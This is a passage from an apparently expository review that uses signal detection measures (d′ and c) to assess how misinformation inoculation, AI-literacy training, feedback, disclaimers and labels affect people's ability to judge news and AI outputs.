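| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.044 (−0.101 to 0.203) | 0.002 (−0.091 to 0.086) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.199 (0.089 to 0.314) | −0.017 (−0.091 to 0.053) |

Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether content is true. Financial incentives were the only intervention that clearly improved discrimination, and they caused no noticeable shift in bias.

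The overseer from the first section catches 60 of 100 flawed outputs and rejects 20 sound ones. If inoculation had its estimated effect on her, she would catch about 64 flawed outputs but reject 23 sound ones. If financial incentives had their estimated effect, she would also catch about 64, but reject only 17 sound ones. Incentives aren't training, but if people can do better when money is at stake, some of their ordinary mistakes come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill.

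The abstract is too negative about media literacy. The interval for its effect on d′ is mostly positive and barely includes zero. A small improvement in discrimination combined with a small increase in skepticism fits the data at least as well as an increase in skepticism alone.

According to the abstract, discrimination also improved after three to four weeks. But in the model described in the supplement, the positive estimates for those weeks appear to be changes in the control group rather than a delayed effect of the training. The inoculated group's advantage over the control group was 0.22 lower after four weeks than immediately after the training. Easier items in the later tests or practice with the test could produce this pattern.

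### Why the two analyses disagree

The network meta-analysis and Simchon and colleagues' analysis differ less on discrimination than their abstracts suggest. The network meta-analysis has a large total sample, but its main comparisons use 19,260 participants, only 729 of whom received inoculation. All 33 experiments in Simchon and colleagues' analysis tested inoculation. The interval from the network meta-analysis extends to a gain of 0.144 in d′, so it can't rule out a small benefit that a much larger analysis might detect.

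The shortage of control groups probably explains part of the gap in numbers. The 2019 study of *Bad News* had 13,564 players but no control group, so those players can't be among the 729. Studies like that add many people to the literature but provide little evidence of what would have happened without the game.

The range of interventions is also part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Lu and colleagues found that inoculation generally raised belief in real information. But when Seabrooke and colleagues looked only at the studies that also appear in the 2023 reanalysis of the games, Lu's estimated effects on belief in real news were mostly negative. This suggests that the games cause more distrust than other inoculations do. However, Simchon and colleagues report that both games and videos improved discrimination without adding bias.

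Another likely reason is the choice of test items. In most of the early *Bad News* studies, the researchers wrote the false posts themselves, often so that each one used a technique from the game. A player who had just learned to recognize impersonation might then be tested on a post written to display it. Real false news may show these techniques less clearly. In an experiment with a larger set of items that had circulated online, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke found that *Bad News* changed neither discrimination nor bias.

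Pooling experiments doesn't correct for poor test items if many of the experiments use the same ones. Later studies of *Bad News* often reused posts from earlier ones. If a true headline is so famous that nobody doubts it, the same flaw affects every study that uses it, and a larger total sample only makes the misleading result look more precise. Seabrooke and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention on a wide range of items instead of reusing a few across experiments.

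The analyses also processed the ratings differently. The earlier reanalysis calculated each person's AUC from the whole rating scale. The network meta-analysis first turned each rating into "true" or "false", then calculated d′ and c. On scales with an odd number of points, it treated the middle rating as missing and excluded participants with missing values. Overall, it lost 28 percent of its participants.

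Those exclusions could matter a lot, because *Bad News* studies usually use a seven-point scale. People who choose the midpoint can't decide, and training might affect them more than it affects people with firm opinions. Reducing the ratings to two categories also makes d′ depend on the assumption that the two distributions are equally wide.

Neither pooled analysis is decisive, but Simchon and colleagues have much more evidence on whether inoculation improves discrimination, and that evidence is best read as showing a small average benefit. It is less clear whether inoculation makes people more skeptical. The network meta-analysis estimates only a small shift, with an interval that comes close to zero, but the randomized experiments with *Bad News* found a larger one.

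Another analysis could be useful if it came from researchers who did not help develop either side's case. Pfänder and Altay preregistered one in December 2024. The slides *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* describe a plan to collect raw data from many kinds of misinformation intervention, convert them to a common format and estimate d′ and c for each intervention. The results would be especially informative if they were reported separately for experiments with control groups and for tests with many true items.

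### Feedback after the game

If a game makes people too suspicious, practice on true items might correct that. Seabrooke and colleagues note that *Bad News* includes little about how to recognize true news, and that it teaches explicit rules even though people often judge headlines fairly well by intuition. They think people might learn more by judging many examples and finding out whether they were right.

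In *Feedback exercises boost discernment for gamified misinformation interventions* (2024), Leder and colleagues tested a version of *Bad News* with added exercises that gave players feedback on their judgments. According to Graham and colleagues, one purpose of the exercises was to discourage players from being overly skeptical.

Seabrooke and colleagues report an ROC analysis of an experiment with 2,558 people, some of whom played the game and did the feedback exercises while others only played the game. Discrimination improved by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback (p = .037) and fell by a non-significant 0.05 without it. Both groups became more inclined to call news false, but the shift was smaller with feedback (0.16) than without it (0.35).

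Feedback therefore limited suspicion more than it improved discrimination. The groups differed in discrimination by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Because both groups played *Bad News*, the experiment is a fair test of what the exercises added, whereas most of the earlier studies could not fairly test the game itself.

Two further experiments had no comparison group. In one, with 419 people, neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. In the other, 882 people improved their discrimination by 0.19 and became slightly more likely to call news true. These results suggest that this sort of training doesn't have to cause blanket skepticism. But Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible, and the largest comes from an experiment without a comparison group.

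### Teaching techniques without teaching distrust

Interventions other than games can also reduce belief in true information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) found that such interventions lowered belief in false information, as intended, but had the drawback of also lowering belief in true information. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite this result as a problem for both fact-checks and media-literacy tips. A fall in both kinds of belief doesn't by itself show that people's ability to tell true information from false stayed the same, since one can fall much more than the other.

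Guo and colleagues tried to avoid that problem. They used a language model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, then turned the results into a briefing on 13 groups of strategies, such as appeals to authority and fear. The full briefing included a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false.

The reminder addresses a weakness of inoculation. True stories can also frighten people or quote authorities, so someone who treats these features as signs of falsehood will reject more true stories. A briefing can teach people to notice the features and warn them that the features don't prove a story false.

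In a preregistered experiment, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions: the full briefing, the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, a simple accuracy prompt, or no briefing. Each person then rated 7 true claims and 13 false, AI-generated claims about recent events.

Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. The full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this comparison was exploratory. The main outcome, the gap between the average ratings of true and false claims, did not improve significantly (p = .39). The AUC, a secondary outcome, rose from about 0.76 to 0.80, which was only just significant (p = .047).

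The briefing seemed to help most with claims on unfamiliar topics, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. This makes sense because people who already know the facts have less need to judge a claim by its style. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which might have influenced their answers. Also, 85 percent of people completed the longer briefings, compared with 92 percent for the other conditions, so those who remained may have been more motivated.

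Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models, and one result suggests the reminder matters. When Gemini 2.5 Flash learned the strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its ratings of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower. People's belief in true claims held steady even when they learned the strategies without the reminder.

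## Training and feedback for people who judge AI outputs

Courses for people who judge AI outputs teach them either to spot the visible mistakes that AI makes or to understand how an AI system works and when it fails, whereas courses on false news teach people to recognize manipulation by other people. Teaching people to spot the visible mistakes in AI-generated images has raised their sensitivity in several experiments. The evidence for short lessons about chatbots is weaker, and part of their effect is to make people more willing to reject whatever the chatbot suggests.

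### Intelligence analysts and AI-generated images

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, watched a 30-minute presentation by an expert, and then judged 40 more. One group saw image set A before the training and set B after, and the other saw them in the reverse order. The signal is an AI-generated image, so a false alarm is a real photograph that the analyst calls AI-generated.

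The presentation showed typical mistakes of image generators, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, shadows that fall the wrong way and objects that couldn't work. It also warned analysts not to rely on any single sign.

Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = .003). The criterion moved by 0.12 toward answering "AI-generated", which was not significant (p = .23). The paper's regression results imply roughly these rates:

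| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images called AI-generated (hits) | 78% | 86% |
| Real photographs called AI-generated (false alarms) | 36% | 33% |

Kamali and colleagues report larger gains, of 9 percentage points in overall accuracy and 14.2 points on real photographs, and conclude that the improvement came mainly from real photographs. That conclusion looks wrong, because the 9 points is the difference between one group's improvement of about 10 points and the other's of about 1. Both groups took the training but saw the image sets in opposite orders, so subtracting one improvement from the other removes the effect of the training and leaves twice the difference in difficulty between the image sets. The average of the two improvements, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate, and most of it comes from AI-generated images. The figures for d′ and c don't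 have this problem, because the researchers averaged them over both orders.

Of the 57 images in the presentation, 50 were AI-generated and 7 were real. This imbalance could easily make people more suspicious, because an analyst might expect the same proportions in the test. If she fully believed that and considered both kinds of error equally bad, her best criterion at a d′ of 1.5 would be about −1.3, and she would call nearly everything AI-generated. She would also have seen many signs of AI generation but few of the oddities that occur in real photographs. Kamali and colleagues tried to counter this by choosing real photographs with defects, such as compression marks.

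The measured shift was far smaller than that, but a p value of .23 doesn't prove there was none. It implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.32 to 0.08, and a shift of 0.32 would be three-quarters as large as the one intervention B caused in the first section. However, some of the measured shift may not be suspicion, because c also falls when AI-generated images become easier to spot. The false-alarm rate didn't rise here, which fits that explanation.

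There was no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice. Practice probably contributed little, since the program moved on to the next image without telling analysts whether they were right. Their written comments also became somewhat more specific. Before the training, a typical comment was "something looks off", and afterwards one analyst wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". However, only 11 analysts commented both before and after.

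### Five minutes of training on faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a much shorter course. People saw a few AI-generated faces with the mistakes pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then judged ten faces with feedback after each. Some participants were "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Other participants did a forced-choice task, in which they saw a real and an AI-generated face side by side and had to pick the AI-generated one.

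| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers: d′ | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Super-recognizers: c | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Super-recognizers: forced choice, correct | 54% | 64% |
| Ordinary participants: d′ | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Ordinary participants: c | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary participants: forced choice, correct | 42% | 48% |

Trained people were better at telling real faces from fake ones, and they were also more likely to call a face "not real". The forced-choice results confirm that their ability to tell the faces apart improved, because general suspicion can't affect those results.

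The ordinary participants gained less from training than their hit rate suggests. They caught 31 percent of the AI-generated faces without training and 51 percent with it, but their d′ rose only from below zero to about zero. Untrained participants found the AI-generated faces more convincing than the real ones. Trained participants no longer did, but they still couldn't tell the two apart.

Gray and colleagues didn't assign people to training at random, and the trained and untrained people came from separate samples. Trained people also spent almost twice as long on each face, so some of the improvement may have come from looking more carefully.

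### Lessons about chatbots

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a written lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then saw eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

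| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected (hits) | 44% | 51% |
| Right solutions rejected (false alarms) | 19% | 37% |
| d′ from these rates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c from these rates | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The rise in false alarms was statistically significant (p = .025), but the rise in hits was not. Students who read the lesson relied less on good advice, but there is no clear evidence that they relied less on bad advice.

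Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students should then have rejected more wrong solutions too. But they did reject slightly more, and the study is too small to rule out a general shift. If both groups had a d′ of 0.54 and differed only in c, the expected rates would all be within 4 percentage points of those in the table, so the apparent fall in d′ could easily be chance. Such lessons don't always have this effect. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

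Taking more time didn't clearly help either. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer on the right solutions also rejected more of them. This suggests that the slower students were more suspicious in general rather than better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

A longer course had more promising results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French middle-school students who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who didn't. In the workshop, students practiced checking a chatbot's answers and improving the prompts they gave it. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which students could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out necessary information.

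The workshop students rejected 48 percent of the bad prompts and 26 percent of the good ones, compared with 33 and 21 percent in the other group. Their d′ was higher (0.53 against 0.28), but not significantly (p = .15). Clerc and colleagues found no difference in response bias, but they measured it with β, the likelihood ratio at the threshold for rejecting a prompt. When d′ is small, β stays close to 1 almost wherever that threshold is. The group rates imply a β between 1.2 and 1.3 for both groups, but a c of about 0.35 for the workshop group and 0.62 for the other, where a lower c means a greater tendency to reject. So the workshop may have made students more inclined to reject prompts in general as well as slightly more discerning.

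There is better evidence that the workshop helped students judge the chatbot's answers. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct after a good prompt than after a bad one, and this difference was larger among workshop students (p = .012). But the comparison includes only prompts that students had accepted. The researchers also assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed before the workshop.

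### Learning which source to trust

Overseers can also learn from experience whether to trust a particular AI system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. The third is the most informative because the researchers randomly decided who received feedback.

In that experiment, 420 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. About half then discussed five of them with a chatbot, while the others saw only a one-line message stating the chatbot's answer. For the first four questions, the researchers had the chatbot always argue for the correct answer (the helpful assistant) or always for the wrong one (the unhelpful assistant). Some students saw the correct answer after each question and others never did.

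For every student, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave in.

| | Assistant helpful so far | Assistant unhelpful so far |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
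| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students learned whether to trust the assistant only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38 and 48 percent was not significant, and it was in the wrong direction. The pattern was the same for the one-line messages, which contained no arguments to evaluate, so students only had to remember whether the assistant had been right before.

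In signal detection terms, students who got feedback shifted their criterion to suit the source, becoming readier to reject anything from an assistant with a bad record and to accept anything from one with a good record. This is sensible, but it makes them more likely to miss errors by an assistant with a good record. All the percentages in the table are miss rates. The highest is for students who had just seen the assistant proved right four times, two-thirds of whom gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of.

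Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The assistant did lose much of its influence because of its bad record. But the gap between 67 and 38 percent for the helpful assistant suggests that feedback can also build trust. Many overseers work with systems that are usually right, and honest feedback could give them the same overconfidence in the system's next answer.

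### Telling true claims from false ones

To decide which of a source's claims to reject, an overseer needs to tell the true ones from the false ones, and the source's overall record doesn't help with that. Jones and colleagues examined this ability by pooling, from all four experiments, 677 cases in which the chatbot disagreed with a participant and its record didn't indicate whether it was right. The chatbot persuaded people 81 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 71 percent when it argued for a falsehood. Those rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.3, with a strong bias toward accepting the chatbot's claims.

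Most of that small advantage came from people who were already confident. For people who were 50 percent confident in their own answer, Jones and colleagues' model predicts almost the same success for true claims (83 percent) as for false ones (82 percent). At 90 percent confidence, it predicts 77 percent for true claims and 60 percent for false ones, which is a d′ of about 0.5. People mostly ask an AI about things they are unsure of, so the smaller gap may be closer to everyday use. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

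With a d′ of 0.3, an overseer can hardly do better than follow the assistant's track record. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, her best criterion is about 7, so she should accept everything. If it is wrong nine times in ten, she should reject everything. She would be right 90 percent of the time in both cases, but she would never catch a reliable assistant's occasional mistakes.

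Results from a study that mixes sources can conflate these two skills. Suppose half of the test outputs come from a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time and half from one that is wrong 90 percent of the time. An overseer who accepts everything from the first and rejects everything from the second catches 90 percent of the flawed outputs and rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. Her overall d′ is about 2.6, but her d′ for each model is zero. Researchers should therefore calculate d′ for each source as well as overall.

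The experiments by Jones and colleagues may be a harder test than ordinary oversight, because the researchers told the chatbots to be as persuasive as possible, let them invent facts, and paid participants nothing extra for correct answers. But the chatbots ran on GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and newer models may defend false answers more skillfully.

### Training that could raise sensitivity

Teaching people what to look for has the best support so far. A sign is useful if it is much more common in flawed outputs than in sound ones. Suppose 30 percent of AI-generated images contain a malformed hand, while 2 percent of real photographs show a hand that looks malformed. A strange hand is then 15 times as common among AI-generated images. If a new image generator makes the mistake in only 3 percent of images, the ratio falls to 1.5. People who keep using the sign will catch very few of the new generator's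 images but raise as many false alarms as before. Courses that teach such signs need regular updating, and testing a course with old images won't reveal that it is out of date.

How a course presents the signs may matter too. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short courses or to none. The courses offered written tips, the same tips with example images, a game of finding the error, ten practice images with feedback, or an explanation of how image generators work. Detection of AI-generated images improved by up to 13 percentage points, and trust in real images held steady. According to Kamali and colleagues, pointing out the typical errors worked best.

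Other courses have made people more suspicious of real images. Kamali and colleagues describe one in which accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on AI-generated faces but fell by 5 on real ones. The loss on real faces matters, but it doesn't amount to blanket skepticism. With similar changes, the overseer from the first section would catch 80 flawed outputs in 100 instead of 60 and wrongly reject 25 sound ones instead of 20, and her d′ would rise from 1.10 to 1.52.

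Practice with feedback can teach people signs of error that nobody has written down, but only if the examples have something in common. Jones and colleagues gave feedback on every question, but the questions ranged from sourdough starters to whether a shrunken Earth would be as smooth as a billiard ball. Four such questions could teach students that the chatbot was unreliable, but not how to recognize its bad arguments. Teaching that would require many right and wrong outputs from the same system on similar tasks. Using equal numbers of each would also keep people from learning to accept or reject everything.

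Knowledge of the subject should also help, although the evidence is less direct than it looks. Jones and colleagues found that students who considered themselves more expert answered more questions correctly at the start but were no better at resisting the chatbot. But that analysis combined true and false claims, so experts who resisted more of the false claims and accepted more of the true ones could have shown no overall difference. People who enjoy effortful thinking did resist more, but for the same reason this doesn't show that they were more discerning. They may have been harder to persuade of anything. Only 3 percent of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

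Subject knowledge still matters after an overseer catches a mistake if she has to correct it herself. The students in Puppart and Aru's study rejected a wrong solution 69 times. Each rejection counts as a hit, but in 47 of those cases the student then chose another wrong answer.

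## Warnings, disclaimers and instructions to distrust

Putting "This system makes mistakes" on every screen costs an employer far less than training its staff. The warning can change an overseer's estimate of the base rate of errors, but it applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help her work out which ones are wrong. An overseer with a d′ of 1.1 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, and expects 5 percent of outputs to be flawed, should accept nearly everything. If a warning leads her to expect 20 percent, her best criterion is about 1.3. With the same d′, she then catches 24 percent of the flawed outputs and also rejects 3 or 4 percent of the sound ones.

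A general warning could still raise sensitivity indirectly by making people read more carefully, as financial incentives may have done in the news studies. But its main effect is likely to be a shift in c.

A warning on a particular output can be evidence about that output. Suppose half the outputs are flawed, and software flags 60 percent of the flawed ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. Without the flags, an overseer with a d′ of 1.1 and a criterion of 0 catches 71 percent of the flawed outputs and rejects 29 percent of the sound ones. If she gives the flags as much weight as their record justifies, she catches 76 percent of the flawed outputs and rejects 18 percent of the sound ones, and her d′ rises to about 1.65. If the flags instead appeared at random on 35 percent of outputs and she trusted them just as much, her d′ would fall to about 0.65.

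### Telling people to distrust an image classifier

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether an instruction to be skeptical helps people who receive AI advice. Their 131 participants, 61 in a laboratory and 70 online, sorted images into two categories. Some classified geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then classified 216 images in a second session with advice from a supposed AI. The researchers had made up the advice, which was right about 90 percent of the time in the first three blocks, then 75, 60 and 45 percent, then 90 percent again in the last three.

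Participants given the neutral instruction read that the AI had done very well in a validation test, that it might still make some errors, and that they should use its classifications. The skeptical instruction contained the same information in a different order. Participants given this version also read that some errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

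The researchers used a Bayesian signal detection model to estimate a range of plausible values of d′ and c for each person and group. Here d′ measures how well people told the two categories of image apart, not how well they spotted wrong advice. Between the first and second sessions, d′ rose by 0.85 with the skeptical instruction (95 percent interval 0.78 to 0.93) and by 0.89 with the neutral one (0.82 to 0.95). Participants given the skeptical instruction gained 0.13 less from right advice, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

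The paper's abstract claims too much in saying that the instruction "worsens" performance. The intervals for the overall gain overlap heavily, and results in one of the four sub-experiments were better with the skeptical instruction. The discussion section more cautiously describes no change, with a small tendency to worsen.

Peters and Scharlau don't report c for each instruction, but they do report how often people accepted the advice. Treating wrong advice as the signal gives these approximate group values:

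| | Neutral instruction | Skeptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (hits) | 54.0% | 55.8% |
| Right advice rejected (false alarms) | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| d′ | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| c | 0.49 | 0.45 |

So the instruction barely changed the criterion either. This may be because both groups received the same information about the AI's accuracy, so the skeptical group had little reason to revise its estimate of the base rate.

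A larger shift would probably have done harm. About 20 percent of the advice was wrong, so with equal penalties for both errors the best c was about 1.2. Both groups already rejected advice much too readily. They answered correctly 79 percent of the time and would have scored 80 percent by accepting every piece of advice.

Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display, and conclude that such disclaimers may not change how people use the output. They note that disclaimers did reduce over-reliance in another study, and suggest that a message may work better if it stays on screen than if people see it only beforehand. Their online participants had to summarize the instructions to show they had understood them, and a single line of small print may well get less attention than those instructions did.

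### Disclaimers that stay on screen

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer that accompanied every piece of advice. Each of 400 people answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw either good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

The researchers randomly assigned people to ordinary advice or to one of three interventions. The first added a disclaimer reminding people to verify the advice because the model might lack context. The second highlighted in red the words to which the model had given a low probability. The third removed the direct answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning.

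The table covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as "right" if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as "accepted" if the person moved more than halfway toward it. d′ and c are calculated from the group acceptance rates.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | | | |
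| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| No direct answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| **Jar estimates** | | | | |
| Ordinary advice | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| No direct answer | 45% | 45% | 0.00 | −0.13 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. The exception was the disclaimer on the logic questions, where people accepted more right advice and less wrong advice. On the jars, the disclaimer seems only to have made people more cautious. That result depends somewhat on how the paper defines acceptance, because d′ rises by 0.1 to 0.3 under its stricter and looser definitions.

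The gain on the logic questions is promising but uncertain. Each group made only about 170 relevant decisions, so the rise of 0.44 in d′ has a rough 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 1.0. The test also used only two questions. The paper found a significant improvement (p = .04) in its main measure, the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the acceptance rate for wrong advice. But that ratio also rises when people simply become more suspicious. Intervention B from the first section would raise it from 2.0 to 2.6 without improving discernment.

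*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that a general warning can improve discernment. The researchers showed 419 people 18 answers from GPT-3.5: six accurate, six with subtle fabrications and six with blatant ones, such as a claim that Napoleon was over seven feet tall. A random half of the participants saw a notice on every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

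| Answers rated inaccurate | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9% | 8% |
| Subtly fabricated | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly fabricated | 48% | 57% |

The warning raised d′ by about 0.23 for subtle fabrications and 0.27 for blatant ones. A change in the criterion alone can't easily explain this, because a shift large enough to raise hits on the subtle fabrications from 25 to 32 percent would also have raised false alarms from 9 to about 12 percent, and false alarms didn't rise. The warning probably made people check the answers against what they knew. However, they had little else to do, since their task was to judge the answers rather than use them.

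In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three cases and then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and 15.3 percent without it. The trial found no effect, but its confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of changing a diagnosis. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the trial can't show whether the warning affected discernment. The students also relied so little on the advice that there was little excess trust for a warning to correct.

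### Warnings about likely errors

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting worked more like a general warning than a warning about particular outputs. On the logic questions, it moved c by 0.41 toward rejecting and hardly changed d′. A language model can give a word a low probability because several other words would have fit equally well, so a red word doesn't necessarily mean the answer is wrong. The researchers note that another method, which predicts which words a person is likely to edit, has worked better in programming.

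Uncertainty language should help more when it matches the model's chance of being right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on this, including experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the model's explanations expressed confidence in line with its accuracy. "I'm not sure, but..." is informative only if it appears more often before wrong answers than before right ones, so if a model hedges everything, the phrase becomes another general disclaimer.

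Warnings about particular kinds of error fall between the two. The review describes a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail improved people's error detection and appropriate reliance in three tasks. For the law firm, a useful notice might tell staff that the software often leaves out exceptions to termination clauses. They could then concentrate on those clauses and treat the rest of the summary as usual.

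Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they review. They also describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Someone who measured only trust would have concluded that the warning worked.

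### Labels on AI-generated and disputed content

An "AI-generated" label applies to a specific item, but it describes how the item was made, not whether it is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested such a label on text in a representative British sample and found that it made the text seem less accurate. Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), they linked this to readers' assumption that AI had written the whole article.

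Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test, in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge social media posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Some participants saw labels on the AI-generated images, some saw labels with occasional mistakes, and some saw none.

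With labels, people correctly rejected 85 percent of false claims with AI-generated images, compared with 82 percent without them. But they also believed fewer true claims with AI-generated images and more false claims with human-made ones. Overall, d′ fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 (p = .046). On average, c did not change significantly, but people leaned further toward "false" on labeled posts and, at least for false claims, further toward "true" on unlabeled ones.

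In this design, labels carried no information about whether a claim was true, because AI-generated images accompanied true and false claims equally often. If AI-generated images accompany false claims more often on a real platform, relying on labels could raise d′. An overseer who already knows that every output comes from AI learns nothing from the label.

A "disputed" label from a fact-checker is much better evidence, but it can make unlabeled items seem more credible than they should, because people assume those items have passed a check. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Pennycook and colleagues on this "implied truth effect". Some of this extra trust is reasonable. Suppose a checker flags 30 percent of flawed outputs and never flags a sound one. The overseer with a d′ of 1.1 can reject everything with a flag and be slightly more trusting of the rest. She still catches 71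 percent of the flawed outputs, but her false alarm rate falls from 29 to 19 percent. If she instead accepts everything without a flag, she catches only 30 percent of the flawed outputs.

Warnings are least useful when people can't tell true from false at all. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two studies of deepfake videos in which warnings produced blanket skepticism. People became more skeptical of both real and fake videos because they couldn't reliably tell them apart.

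### Toward the best criterion or past it

A general warning can help people who are too trusting, as the physicians in the heart-sound study were once the AI became unreliable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice was wrong. In one of its experiments, access to advice lowered the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points, or by 11 when something was at stake. In such cases, a shift toward rejecting AI advice can prevent errors even if d′ stays the same.

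To find out whether a warning does more good than harm, an employer can randomly assign overseers to work with or without it and measure both rates. The warning is worthwhile if the rise in the hit rate, divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate, exceeds β*, the best threshold for rejecting an output. This test doesn't depend on the shape of the humps. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, the disclaimer raised hits by 8 points and false alarms by 6, a ratio of about 1.3. Taking those rates at face value, and counting both errors as equally bad:

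| Share of advice that is wrong | β* | Best c | Effect of moving from c = 0.56 to 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 | Helps, and a stronger warning might help more |
| 43% | 1.3 | 0.5 | Moves past the best criterion, with no net benefit |
| 10% | 9.0 | 3.9 | Harms people who were already too suspicious |

In the last case, the disclaimer would be worthwhile only if a miss were about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

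If people answer before they see the advice, the relevant base rate is how often the AI is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI is wrong on 7 of those, or 21 percent. If the two are equally accurate, the AI is wrong in half of their disagreements. This is why *Beyond AI advice* finds that a neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and leaning toward acceptance is best when the AI is more accurate.

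The best criterion also changes when the system's accuracy changes. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, it was about 1.9 while 10 percent of the advice was wrong, and about 0.3 in the middle blocks, where 40 percent was wrong. No single instruction at the start could suit both periods. An employer that monitors its system could instead show overseers the recent error rate for similar outputs and update it when performance drops. Overseers would then know roughly how far to adjust, which they can't learn from a warning that the system "can make mistakes", since that is true whether it is wrong 1 percent of the time or half the time.

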